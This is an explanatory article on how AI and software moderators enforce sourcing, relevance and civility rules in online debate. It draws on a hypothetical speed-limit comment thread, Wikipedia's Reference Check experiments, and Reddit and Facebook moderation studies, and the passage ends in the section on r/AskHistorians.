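# AI moderators and epistemic norms in public debate

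## Epistemic norms, moderators and what counts as distortion

Moderation means keeping a discussion within its rules. On newspaper comment pages and message boards, paid staff and volunteers have long done this by hand, with help from filters that search for forbidden words. An AI moderator is software that does part of this work, using a machine-learning model to flag, remove, label or answer what people write. The model is now usually a large language model, which is trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. A forum can give the model a comment and a rule in plain English, and the model will return a verdict and a reason.

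Some forums have rules that no word filter could apply, such as requiring a source for factual claims or requiring comments to stay on the question. These are epistemic norms, which are rules about how people should make and support claims. Civil norms are rules about how people should treat each other, such as bans on insults and threats. Theorists of democratic discussion draw a similar distinction. In *AI and Deliberation*, Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025) list civility and rationality as separate standards for a good debate, with rationality meaning that people give reasons and evidence. They add reciprocity, meaning that people answer one another, and equality, meaning that everyone has a genuine chance to take part.

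### One thread under three rules

Suppose a local newspaper asks its readers whether the council should cut the speed limit on Mill Road from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and five people answer. Most comment pages have threads like this.

| Comment | Sourcing rule: factual claims need a reference | Relevance rule: comments must bear on the question | Civility rule: no insults or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
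| Priya, in favour: injuries fell by a fifth when the next town did this (with a link to that town's report) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tom, against: lower limits push traffic into side streets, as everybody knows | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ruth, in favour: a car hit her son outside the school in March | Doubtful: what could she link to? | Passes | Passes |
| Dan, against: the council cannot even collect the bins on time | Fails | Doubtful | Passes |
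| Lee, against: only an idiot could miss page 9 of Priya's report, where injuries are already falling before the limit changed | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Lee's comment contains the thread's only insult and its best objection. Dan's point about the bins is irrelevant if the question is road safety, but it might be relevant if the question is whether this council could enforce a new limit.

A moderator who removed every failing or doubtful comment would leave only Priya on the page. The whole opposition to the lower speed limit would be gone, although none of the rules mention speed limits. Counting the remaining comments can't settle whether that is unfair. If opponents really did offer less evidence, a thinner opposition results from the newspaper's choice to adopt a sourcing rule. But that rule doesn't require removing Tom. If the moderator had asked where his claim came from, he might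 have found a traffic study, or dropped "everybody knows" and offered the point as an opinion. Removing him without asking is distortion, which is a change that moderation makes to who speaks, which views appear or how they fare, beyond what the stated rule requires.

### What a moderator can do

After deciding that Tom's comment breaks the sourcing rule, a moderator must still choose how to respond. The mildest option is a message before publication that asks Tom for a source but leaves him free to add one, rewrite the comment or post it anyway. After publication, the moderator can label the claim as unsourced or publicly ask for a source in the thread. The moderator can also hide the comment by moving it down the page or putting it behind a warning that readers must click through. The most severe options are to remove the comment and, after repeated removals, to suspend Tom's account. New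 Public's *Understanding how norms shape digital spaces* adds measures that apply to a whole forum, such as displaying the rules and giving good contributions more prominence.

Moderating by speaking in a discussion instead of deleting from it is called facilitation, and social scientists have studied it for much longer than computer scientists have. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) reports that human moderators tend to escalate in an informal order. They start by explaining the rules, summarizing or helping someone improve a point, then move on to threats, and discipline people only as a last resort. Timing is hard even for experienced moderators. Stepping in too late lets a quarrel escalate, and stepping in needlessly can make a thread more hostile.

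The harm a mistake does also depends on the action the moderator takes. If a moderator wrongly decides that Priya's comment lacks a source, answering a question before posting takes her a few seconds, whereas removal means she loses the comment. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Asking used to take more work than deleting because someone had to write each question by hand. With a language model, it takes little more.

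### Where people agree about violations

It is harder to win consent for epistemic rules than for civil ones. *Norm Violations in Online Discourse* (Barnoy, Freiman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vague idea of "toxic" content with a list of norms that a comment can violate. The study was a collaboration between academics and OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news publishers. It drew on users' comments and their responses to moderation scenarios to identify eight recurring types of violation. Five are civil: hate speech, threats of violence, personal attacks, sexually explicit remarks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The other three are epistemic: false, misleading and conspiratorial claims. Users were relatively consistent about whether they wanted civil violations removed, but disagreed widely about epistemic ones.

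Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed a survey that OpenWeb ran among registered users of the comment pages on AOL, a US news portal. The 863 participants read the same 16 real comments, two of each of eight types, and chose whether to keep or remove each one. Barnoy reports results only for the ten uncivil comments, so there is no matching figure for the epistemic ones. Across 8,588 decisions, users kept the uncivil comment 66% of the time. The figure was 84% for doxxing, 70% for personal attacks, 66% for violence, 56% for sexually explicit remarks and 54% for hate speech. The vote on five of the ten comments was within about eight points of an even split.

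These figures fit poorly with OpenWeb's claim that nearly everyone agrees personal attacks, doxxing and hate speech should not be tolerated. Some of the gap probably comes from the survey's design, since two comments cannot represent a whole category and participants saw them without the article or the rest of the thread. The reasons users gave explain more of it, as many saw a violation but opposed removal. Users justified 38% of decisions to leave a comment up by saying it was not toxic at all, and another 35% by saying it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. They cited free speech in about 8%.

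The same may be true of epistemic violations. Barnoy and his co-authors measured agreement about removal, and a reader can think a claim false and still want it left up so that others can answer it. Wiesner's *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* (2026) found this pattern in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users. The experiment varied the kind of offence, whether a human or an AI moderated, whether the decision was explained, and which action followed. People generally favoured deletion for insults, but for misinformation they preferred more interactive responses such as counterspeech (a public reply). They also accepted moderation by humans more readily than by AI. The 2025 study leads to similar advice. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary, *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?*, civil violations often call for quick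 removal, while labels, added context, counterspeech or some friction before sharing may suit epistemic ones better.

### Why epistemic rules are harder to enforce legitimately

In *New Atlantis 2.0* (2025), however, the same four researchers drew on their time as consultants to OpenWeb and concluded that users care about the epistemic health of a conversation no less than about its civility. The industry's tools are far better developed for civility. OpenWeb's published moderation standards (2021) also emphasise civility, as the first harms they list are hostility, hate, violence, personal attacks and the release of personal information. Epistemic norms also seem worth having. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How do we stop people from sharing misinformation?*, Barnoy and colleagues found that clear norms about how to share information can significantly reduce the spread of misinformation.

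Epistemic norms are hard to enforce because moderators may have to ask people to accept a view on the question they are debating. Lee can see what the newspaper objected to in the word "idiot", even while thinking the objection prissy. If a moderator removes Tom's comment as misleading, Tom has to accept the moderator's view of where traffic goes, which is what people in the thread are arguing about. Enforcement then looks like taking a side, and sometimes it is. Epistemic violations are also harder to identify, which is the central argument of *New Atlantis 2.0*. People also have no common standard to appeal to. Record and Miller, in a paper for the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, attribute the spread of fake news partly to the absence of stable norms about posting and sharing on social media.

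The legitimacy of moderation depends on more than correct decisions. Drawing on research into procedural justice, Barnoy argues that people accept moderation more readily when they can connect it to a rule they understand and to a process that treats them neutrally and gives reasons. An epistemic rule that half the participants interpret differently fails that test, even when the moderator applies it carefully.

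A sourcing rule can avoid part of this problem if the moderator checks only whether a reference is there, not whether the claim is true. Barnoy and his co-authors studied false, misleading and conspiratorial claims, so their finding does not show that users would disagree as much over a missing link. But this narrow version of the rule is also weaker, since Tom could satisfy it with a link to any website that agrees with him. If the moderator also judges whether the source is good or supports the claim, the old disagreements return. Critics could also object that even the narrow version puts people like Ruth at a disadvantage to those who have published references to hand. Relevance rules have no such narrow version, as the example of Dan's bins shows.

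Enforcing a rule also means deciding whose reading of it prevails. In the AOL data, a proprietary system that combined OpenWeb's own software with outside tools such as Google's Perspective sorted each comment first. It either published the comment and sent it to a human for checking, or held it until a human approved it. A paid moderator then made the final decision. The system was ready to publish seven of the ten uncivil comments, and the professionals approved five. Users agreed with the system in 65% of decisions and with the professionals in 54%. Both figures are low. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.19 for users and the system and 0.09 for users and the professionals. Barnoy warns against reading the system's small lead as proof that it was more legitimate or more accurate, since professionals answer for legal and reputational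 risks that ordinary users can ignore. All three groups were applying a threshold, and somebody had to decide whose would count, even for civil comments, where agreement ought to be easiest.

### Four questions about distortion

The complaint that AI moderation will skew public debate covers four different worries, and each needs its own evidence.

One form of distortion occurs when a moderator's errors fall unevenly on different viewpoints. A false positive is an acceptable comment treated as a violation, and a false negative is a real violation that the moderator misses. Overall accuracy cannot show whether these errors tilt a debate. If a moderator wrongly removes 50 of 1,000 acceptable comments, 500 from each side of the Mill Road question, its false positive rate is 5% whether it removes 25 from each side or 45 from one and 5 from the other. With the uneven split, however, one side loses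 9% of its acceptable comments and the other loses 1%. The test is to compare error rates on comments that differ only in viewpoint.

Measuring whether moderation drives people away requires counting people, because someone who gives up after one removal leaves no further comments to misjudge. Researchers have neglected this side of the subject. Of the 171 articles on AI and online discussion that Friess and colleagues had gathered by mid-2022, 115 dealt with rationality and few with equality. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analyses interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 communities. The moderators gave priority to excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to correct a violation after warnings or temporary bans, and openly accepted a loss of equality as a result. It is fair to ask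 whether an AI moderator can tell such people from those who are merely bad at finding links.

A system may also narrow the range of arguments without silencing anyone, for example by nudging every contributor towards the same few sources and the same measured tone. This narrowing is called homogenization, and it can be measured by counting the distinct arguments, sources or styles in comparable discussions with and without the system.

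The last test is whether someone can capture the system, meaning control it and use it for their own ends. That party might be the forum's owner, the company that supplies the model, a government, or an organised group of users who have learned what triggers a removal. Good scores on the other tests offer little protection, because a system that is even-handed when tested may later run on different instructions. The relevant evidence concerns who can change the rules and whether outsiders would notice.

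All of these questions need a comparison, but there is no neutral baseline, because leaving people alone also shapes a discussion. *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* (Petrova, 2026) reports a four-week field experiment on Reddit in which the hostility that kept most people quiet drove the most active posters to write more. Of the 520 participants, 189 wrote nothing, according to Actu Alt Plus' *189 participants sur 520 n’ont rien écrit* (2026). Participation can therefore be poor even in an unmoderated thread.

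An AI moderator should be compared with whatever the forum would otherwise use. On AOL, that was a paid moderator who blocked half of the uncivil comments in the sample. On a small message board, it may be a volunteer who is asleep when an argument starts, or a word filter that would catch Lee's "idiot" but take no account of page 9. The newspaper with the Mill Road thread might have to choose between an AI moderator, a page where Lee's tone puts Ruth off writing again, and closing the comments.

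## What happens when software asks contributors for a source

A newspaper thinking of asking Tom for a source before it publishes his comment could learn from two large experiments on Wikipedia. In both, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the encyclopedia, tested a tool called Reference Check, which prompts inexperienced editors to add a citation. The foundation chose at random which editors would get the prompt. The tool follows a simple rule written into code and contains no language model, so the results show what happens when software asks for a source, without the complication of an AI model misreading what people wrote.

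### The rule and the prompt

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in 2024, requires that readers be able to trace everything in an article to a reliable published source. Editors may not add a fact that no such source has published, even if they know it is true. Quotations need an inline citation, meaning a reference attached to the passage itself, and so does anything that other editors have challenged or probably will. The cited source must directly support the text. Whoever adds the material must find the source, and other editors may remove text that lacks a required citation.

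Editors can also tag the passage "citation needed" and wait. In a 2006 email quoted in the policy's notes, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales argued instead for removing such claims "aggressively" unless someone could source them. The notes also caution editors against concentrating on unsourced material from one point of view, since this can look like a breach of Wikipedia's separate neutrality policy. Once an editor supplies a source, anyone who removes the text has to name a specific problem with it.

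Reference Check applies a much cruder rule. Its source code, the Wikimedia Foundation's *AddReferenceEditCheck.js*, runs when someone moves to publish an edit. It looks for added passages of at least 50 characters that contain no reference, skipping headings, image captions and table cells. If it finds one, it displays a prompt that the editor can accept or decline. Accepting opens a form for building a citation. Declining brings up a request for a reason: the editor is uncertain, the information is common knowledge, a reference is irrelevant here, or something else. The editor can still publish after choosing any of these reasons.

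The code doesn't assess meaning. Tom's claim that lower limits push traffic into side streets is 43 characters long, and adding "as everybody knows" brings it to 63. The tool would query only the longer version. It is stricter than the policy in one respect, because the policy requires citations only for quotations and for material that someone has disputed or is likely to dispute, not for every long sentence. It is also laxer, because any reference satisfies it.

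### Two randomized tests

The first test ran on 11 Wikipedias, including the Arabic, French, Japanese, Spanish and Yoruba editions, from 18 February to 4 April 2024. The software put half of the users in a test group, which could see the prompt, and half in a control group, which could not. Neisler (2024) analysed the results for the Foundation in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, which covered people without an account and people with 100 or fewer edits. The main measure was the share of published new-content edits that included a new reference and were not reverted (undone by another editor) within 48 hours. In the test group, 4,275 of 10,072 edits (42.4%) met that standard, compared with 2,061 of 10,875 (19%) in the control group.

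Of 10,100 published edits that had triggered the prompt, 51.8% came with a reason for declining to add a source: "other" (17.6%), uncertainty (14.9%), common knowledge (12.7%) or irrelevance (6.6%). Neisler uses the irrelevance figure as the false positive rate, but notes that it misses people who were shown the prompt by mistake and picked no reason. It is probably also too low because some of the people who answered "common knowledge" must have been right, and Wikipedia's policy would not have required a citation from them.

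Editors in Sub-Saharan Africa, the tool's intended audience, chose "common knowledge" more often than any other reason, and only 1.7% of their prompted edits were marked "irrelevant". The sample was small, with around 200 new-content edits in each group. Still, the result fits the worry about people like Ruth, since what everyone in a district knows may never have appeared in print.

English Wikipedia had not taken part in the first test, and volunteers there asked for the tool. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports on a second test there, with data from 8 November to 8 December 2025. The share of new-content edits that included a reference and were not reverted was 56.3% in the control group and 68.3% in the test group. It rose from 60.5% to 70.6% on desktop and from 22.0% to 47.8% on the mobile website. The control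 group's share was nearly three times that of the first test, which left less room for the prompt to improve it, although the Foundation had also changed its measurement system between the tests.

In the same analysis, mobile edits were 17.5 times as likely to include a new reference when the prompt appeared, at 48.9% against 2.8%. This difference is much larger than the one between 56.3% and 68.3% because the two comparisons cover different edits. The 56.3% and 68.3% come from comparing everyone in the test group with everyone in the control group, including people who cited a source unasked and so never saw the prompt. The 17.5 comes from comparing edits that triggered the prompt with control edits that would have triggered it.

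Suppose each group publishes 100 edits, 60 of which would include a reference without a prompt. The prompt can affect only the other 40. If it persuades half of those editors, the share of edits with references rises from 0% to 50% among the 40, and from 60% to 80% across the whole group. Comparing only the 40 measures the prompt's effect on the people it interrupts. A forum that wants to know how many of its edits will have references needs to compare the whole groups as they were assigned.

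Both comparisons count only published edits, so they leave out people who saw the prompt and gave up.

### Contributors who give up

The Wikimedia Foundation measured this loss separately, using the completion rate, the share of edits that were published after reaching the point where the prompt would appear. In the 2025 test, the prompt cut this rate from 94.0% to 87.6% on desktop and from 74.1% to 69.4% on mobile, a statistically significant drop. In an interim report, when the relative loss was well below 10%, the Foundation saw no cause for concern.

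The 2025 rates are a better guide than those from the 2024 test, which appeared to show a larger drop in completion, 10% overall and 24.3% on mobile. In 2024 the software tagged eligible edits only after publication, so Neisler had to compare edits that triggered the prompt with all control edits that reached the save stage, including small corrections. The 24.3% drop therefore probably reflects both people giving up and the ordinary difference in completion between adding a paragraph and fixing a typo. According to Neisler's text and code, the 2024 figures also count only edits that were not reverted, although the Foundation's 2025 summary describes them as including reverted edits.

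A prompt that discourages some people and improves the work of others can raise or lower the number of good contributions. The number of surviving edits is the number of attempts times the completion rate times the share of published edits that survive. In 2025 that share rose from 75.5% to 77.9% on desktop and from 56.4% to 66.7% on mobile. The table applies these rates to 1,000 attempted edits. Its last row uses the share of surviving edits that included a new reference.

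| Per 1,000 attempted edits | Desktop, no prompt | Desktop, prompt | Mobile, no prompt | Mobile, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 940 | 876 | 741 | 694 |
| Still there after 48 hours | 710 | 682 | 418 | 463 |
| Still there, with a new reference | 218 | 465 | 12 | 226 |

The published rates have slightly different denominators, so this calculation is an illustration and not a result of the experiment, but it shows why the outcomes differ between desktop and mobile. On desktop, the prompt reduces completions by 6.8% and improves survival by only 3.2%, so about 28 fewer edits survive. On mobile, it reduces completions by 6.3% and improves survival by 18.2%, so about 45 more edits survive.

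The gain is less certain than the loss. Under the Foundation's most cautious statistical model, the improvement in survival could have been due to chance, though simpler comparisons favoured the prompt. If survival on mobile had not improved, the 418 would have fallen to about 391.

Raw counts from 2024 allow a rough check. The control group published 9,078 eligible edits, of which 6,758 survived, and the test group published 8,255, of which 6,321 survived. If the two groups attempted similar numbers of edits, as random assignment should ensure, the prompt reduced surviving contributions by about 6.5% across both platforms while more than doubling the number with a reference.

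An encyclopedia might gladly accept the tradeoff shown in the desktop column. Other editors would have undone roughly 36 of the 64 unpublished edits, and the amount of surviving text without a new reference falls by more than half. But the encyclopedia also loses 28 acceptable contributions.

Neisler also measured how many people came back. Of 900 registered editors whose edits had triggered the prompt and survived, 71 (7.9%) made another surviving edit in their second month, against 59 of 867 (6.8%) in the control group. The analysis presents this as a 16% improvement, but the difference is about a dozen people and could easily be chance. Even fewer returned to make a properly referenced new contribution (1.6% against 1.2%), and Neisler could not confirm that this difference was statistically significant. So there is little sign that the prompt drove these newcomers away or taught them a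 lasting habit of citing sources. The figures leave out everyone who abandoned the edit, the people a moderator worried about losing newcomers would most want to follow.

### Whether a citation makes an edit better

An edit that survives for 48 hours is one that other editors have let stand. They may have done so because it is accurate, because its footnote makes it look respectable, or because nobody has read it closely. In the 2025 test, edits with new references survived more often, but Irene Florez, the Foundation's analyst on the test, described this as an association, not proof that references cause survival.

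The 2024 revert rates show how a prompt can change the meaning of a citation. They cover the eligible edits in each group.

| Share of edits that other editors undid within 48 hours | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Edits without a new reference | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| Edits with a new reference | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| All eligible edits | 25.6% | 23.4% |

Edits with a new reference and edits without one both did worse with the prompt, yet the total improved. This is possible because the prompt raised the share of eligible edits with a new reference from 7% to 40%. The most likely explanation is that people who added a reference because of the prompt wrote better edits than those who declined and weaker ones than those who cite sources without being asked, so their move from one group to the other lowered the average of both.

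A citation that someone volunteers is therefore stronger evidence of good work than one that someone supplies on request. A requested reference is still a useful signal, since prompted edits with a reference fared about twice as well as those without. Under the Foundation's plan for the 2025 test, the team would block the rollout and check the reliability of the sources if references became more common and editors also undid a larger share of the edits containing them. The 2024 figures already showed both changes. They don't prove that the new sources were bad, however, because any prompt that recruits less careful writers would produce the same pattern.

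The prompt may have failed on Vietnamese Wikipedia, where the revert rate rose by 5.2 percentage points. Editors undid 20.4% of prompted edits that had added a reference, compared with 12.2% of control edits that had none. Neisler had no explanation and recommended further investigation.

The effects also depend on which edits trigger the prompt. In June 2024 a rewrite of the code made the prompt appear for large additions to existing paragraphs as well as for new paragraphs. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Measure impact of change to Reference Check logic* compares the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after. Editing sessions with a prompt rose by 46.4%. About 10% more people added new content with a reference, but unreferenced additions grew faster, so the share of new-content edits with a reference fell by 14.8%. The revert rate rose by 19%.

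This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the 19% overstates the damage. The revert rate rose by only 6% on desktop and 10.7% on mobile. The overall increase was larger probably because a higher share of edits came from mobile, where reverts are more common. In November the team decided to restore the old trigger because the effect was not clearly positive. For five months, though, Wikipedia had enforced its sourcing rule far more often without changing the rule's wording.

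Language models now make references easy to produce, which weakens the signal further. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that chatbot text often cites a source that does not contain the claim. The organisation, which supports students and academics who write for Wikipedia, uses software that detects AI-written text to find passages likely to fail verification. English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against adding chatbot text in March 2026. Reference Check would not flag such a passage, because it only looks for a footnote. Catching the problem requires reading the source and judging its quality, and source quality has long been disputed on Wikipedia.

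### Evidence in places where people argue

Mckay, Makri and Buchanan (2024), in *[citation needed]*, looked at how people use evidence in three Reddit communities with different norms. In r/DebunkThis, people ask others to test dubious claims, and anyone starting a thread must state the claim and provide at least one source. In r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, and the rules neither require nor discourage evidence. In r/Conspiracy, people discuss conspiracy theories under rules that welcome all views. The researchers captured the 50 most active threads in each during 2022 and classified a sample of the links, images and quotations.

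Links appeared in 33.1% of posts in r/DebunkThis, 6.5% in r/Conspiracy and 4.7% in r/ChangeMyView. All three communities use the same software, so Mckay and colleagues attribute the differences to local norms. That is plausible, but people who enjoy checking claims will also join communities where others do it. Unlike the Wikipedia experiments, the study cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the people it attracts.

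Its account of how people used their links is more useful here. Posters in r/Conspiracy linked to real news reports and authoritative data, often selectively. One cited OpenVAERS, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination, to argue that side effects were more common than someone else had said. A report in the underlying database does not mean that a vaccine caused the problem. Another poster used footage of the bombing of the Georgia Guidestones, a granite monument in the United States, and connected its timestamp of 04:33:33 to a seminary's dating of the crucifixion to 3 April, AD 33. Both posts would satisfy a rule that asks only for a link. In the sample, r/DebunkThis was the only one of the three communities where posters used links to question the credibility of each other's sources.

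The figures for r/ChangeMyView are also a reason for caution about judging a debate by its links. Few posts there contained links, but 22% quoted a passage to support a point, and across the three communities these quotations came from other posters more often than from outside sources. People were answering what someone had just said, as Lee does on the Mill Road thread when he uses Priya's own link against her. Mckay and colleagues conclude that communities should set their own standards, and that not every conversation needs technical evidence.

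### What an encyclopedia can show about debate

Wikipedia also offers evidence on whether enforcing a norm changes the people who break it. Its neutrality norm requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly and without editorial bias, and editors can put a banner on an article they think violates it. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, studied about 7,500 articles whose neutrality was in dispute in 2013. They counted words from ten lists associated with slanted writing, such as emotive terms and Wikipedia's own "words to watch". For each article, they fitted trends to the 40 revisions before the banner and the 40 after, and tested whether the slope changed.

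For nine of the ten lists, articles used between 1.9% and 8.7% fewer of the listed words after 40 revisions. The researchers then followed 4,378 editors whose own text somebody had corrected for neutrality. These editors used somewhat fewer words from four lists, including negative and strongly subjective terms, but their use of the other six, including "words to watch", did not change significantly. Discussing the correction on a talk page made little difference to their style. Newer editors became more active after a correction, which the researchers tentatively attribute to learning that somebody was paying attention. They note that this partly conflicts with earlier research in which reverts discouraged newcomers.

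The study had no comparison group of similar articles without banners, so other changes on Wikipedia could account for some of the trend, and word lists catch only the most obvious kinds of slant. If the results are right, the articles improved even though most of their authors' habits did not. Pavalanathan and colleagues suspect that the banners attract a dedicated group of editors who clean up the articles.

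Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so when Tom leaves a sentence without a source, a stranger can find one, soften the claim or delete it. On the Mill Road thread, other people can reply to Tom's comment with a study, but only he can rewrite it. If Wikipedia's rules work mainly by getting other people to repair the text, they will do less for a debate, where people can revise only their own words.

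An encyclopedia reports what reliable sources have already published, so its editors can reasonably reject anything else, but people in a debate also offer experience, proposals and objections to one another's reasoning, much of which has no source and doesn't need one. Neither Reference Check experiment recorded which side of a dispute an editor was on, so neither can show whether asking for sources reduces contributions from one viewpoint more than another.

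The completion figures probably carry over best to public debate, as a rough minimum for the share of posts a prompt would stop. Those editors had already written their text and tried to publish it, on a site known for citing sources, yet an optional prompt for a source still stopped between 6% and 7% of the edits that would otherwise have appeared. Someone posting about the speed limit outside a school has less reason to expect a request for a source and may give up sooner. Reddit's prompts before posting are closer to that situation because they interrupt people who are writing to one another.

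## What relevance and evidence rules do to discussions

Volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules in each of Reddit's thousands of communities, called subreddits. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (Fang, Yang and Zhu, 2023) examined the rules of 100 popular subreddits and found that 79 required posts to stay on topic, while 23 required information to be verifiable. Moderators can enforce such rules by showing them to people, checking posts before they appear, or removing posts afterwards. Researchers have tested each of these methods, mostly on Reddit.

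### Showing people the rules

People who run forums sometimes worry that prominent rules will frighten off newcomers. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this with the moderators of r/science, a subreddit about new research that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, software pinned a message to the top of randomly chosen threads. The message, reproduced in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice) and gave the number of moderators, 1,200. The moderators arranged not to know which threads had the message, so it could not sway their decisions.

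The analysis covers 2,190 threads and 18,264 comments by first-time commenters. The message raised the chance that a newcomer's comment stayed up by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%, and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. One possible reason, according to *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (Matias, 2019), is that people who stay away for fear of harassment join in once they see the rules.

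The moderators got more good comments but also more comments to remove. If a group of threads without the message attracted 100 newcomer comments, moderators would keep about 53 and remove 47. With the message, the same threads would attract about 170, and moderators would keep about 103 and remove 67. These figures are only an illustration, made by multiplying two averages, but they fit Matias's first analysis of the data, in which total removals in ordinary threads rose by 36%.

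That first analysis also included 24 sessions in which readers asked scientists questions. Pinning a message cut newcomers' comments by 65.5% in those sessions but increased them by 59% in ordinary threads. The message for the question sessions was longer, explained how students and academics could display their credentials, and left out the number of moderators. Matias suggests that it may have convinced some people that r/science was not for them, or discouraged off-topic questions. The finding is tentative because it rests on 24 sessions and an unplanned comparison. But a newspaper should not assume that displaying its rules will always bring more people in.

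The software could observe only people who commented, so Matias could not tell whether the same people behaved better or different people chose to write. The study also counted all kinds of removals together, so newcomers who made fewer jokes would look the same in the data as newcomers who kept closer to the topic.

### Checking a post before it appears

In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) tested a Reddit tool that compares a draft with patterns chosen by a subreddit's moderators. If the draft breaks a rule, the tool can show a message, block the post or both. In r/AskReddit, it can refuse any title that does not end in a question mark. Another rule, a crude relevance rule, checked drafts for words related to technical support and warned people that the subreddit did not allow such requests. Like Wikipedia's Reference Check, the tool matched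 text without understanding it, but it could also stop someone from posting.

The experiment ran for 63 days in 2023 and covered 97,616 people who began a post on a desktop computer in one of 33 subreddits. Software randomly chose whether each person saw the tool, and the researchers then followed that person for 28 days.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
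| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts that stayed up | 43.5% | 52.7% |

People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but slightly more of their posts survived. The drop in submissions is more certain than the increase in surviving posts, which is estimated at 5.8%, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.6% to 11.2%. Moderators benefited most clearly, because they or their software had to act on about 8,200 fewer posts. Automatic removals fell by 35%.

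Human moderators did not remove fewer posts. The researchers suspect that two effects cancelled out, with some people giving up on posts that moderators would have removed and others changing their drafts just enough to satisfy the pattern, which left moderators to catch those posts later. Among people who submitted something, moderators removed 17.7% more from the group with the tool. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because the tool influenced who submitted a post, so the two groups were no longer alike. Still, a sourcing rule would invite the same kind of evasion.

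Newcomers and regulars responded in much the same way. The tool had no clear effect on how often people visited or contributed over the following month, although the estimates were all slightly negative. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Reddit. The 33 subreddits had volunteered or accepted an invitation, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the tool than most. The results also concern only posts that open a thread. People replying in the middle of an argument have less time and are angrier, so they might react differently to an interruption.

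### Removing comments

Moderators hope that removing a comment will also change what its author does next. This is difficult to test, because people who have just posted something hostile may calm down on their own.

In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied comment removal in r/ChangeMyView. Moderators there remove hostile comments, comments that fail to challenge the original post, and comments without substance, including bare links. Between January 2015 and March 2018 they removed 22,788 comments by hand. They took more than two hours to remove about 40% of these, and some commenters kept commenting in the meantime.

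The researchers compared the last comment such people wrote before the removal with the first one they wrote after it. They matched each person with someone whose removal came slightly later, so that both had the same time to cool off but only one had already had a comment removed. They found 775 such pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the thread where the removed comment appeared. In both settings, people were less likely to break the rules in their next comment if a moderator had already removed one.

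The researchers could not trace any other improvement to the removal. People swore less, won more votes and persuaded others more often after a removal, but these gains either appeared in the matched group too or showed up only in a simpler before-and-after comparison. The method covers only one comment before the removal and one after, and it combines removals for hostility with removals for irrelevance. It also leaves out everyone who quit, and people who had a comment removed were somewhat more likely than other members to leave r/ChangeMyView.

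An automatic system acts within moments, so the same method would not work for it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a different one to study 412 million Facebook comments by 1.3 million American users in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. It hid comments above one threshold from the default view and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are almost identical, so any sharp difference in what the commenters did next is probably due to the software's action.

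First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week, and deletion reduced that by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments they wrote from about 13 to between 8 and 9, so much of the first week's improvement came from people commenting less. Each remaining comment was only about a quarter less likely to break the rule. Over 28 days, the reduction in commenting faded until it was indistinguishable from zero, while the reduction in violations persisted.

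Deletion also affected other participants. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented about 0.9 later violations and 13 later comments per thread. Similar threads just below the threshold went on to have 1.5 violations and 28 comments. Most of the drop in violations came from people other than the original author. Losing nearly half of the remaining conversation is a drawback even when the deletion is correct, though a newspaper might be glad to see a quarrel end early.

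Hiding comments had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour. People whose comments were deleted received a warning, but people whose comments were hidden may never have noticed. The warning may therefore explain much of deletion's effect, in which case a forum might be able to correct people without deleting what they write. The study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion. It also measures each action only near the score that triggers it, and it compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. Most importantly, the rule concerns civility, so the results do not show that Tom would start citing traffic studies if software deleted his comment.

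### A strict evidence rule in practice

The rules of r/AskHistorians, where members of the public ask questions about history, come much closer to requiring evidence. For *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) interviewed the forum's moderators and users, observed the forum for almost a year, and obtained the full record of one popular thread, including the comments moderators had removed. Answers must be original, detailed and based on good historical practice. Contributors must provide sources if asked, and Wikipedia does not count. The rules also forbid jokes, digressions and anecdotes.

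In April 2017 someone asked about the context of old photographs of men in uniform watching a sex show. The question drew 15,023 upvotes, which pushed it up the page and brought in many people who did not know the rules. They left 723 comments, and moderators kept 39.

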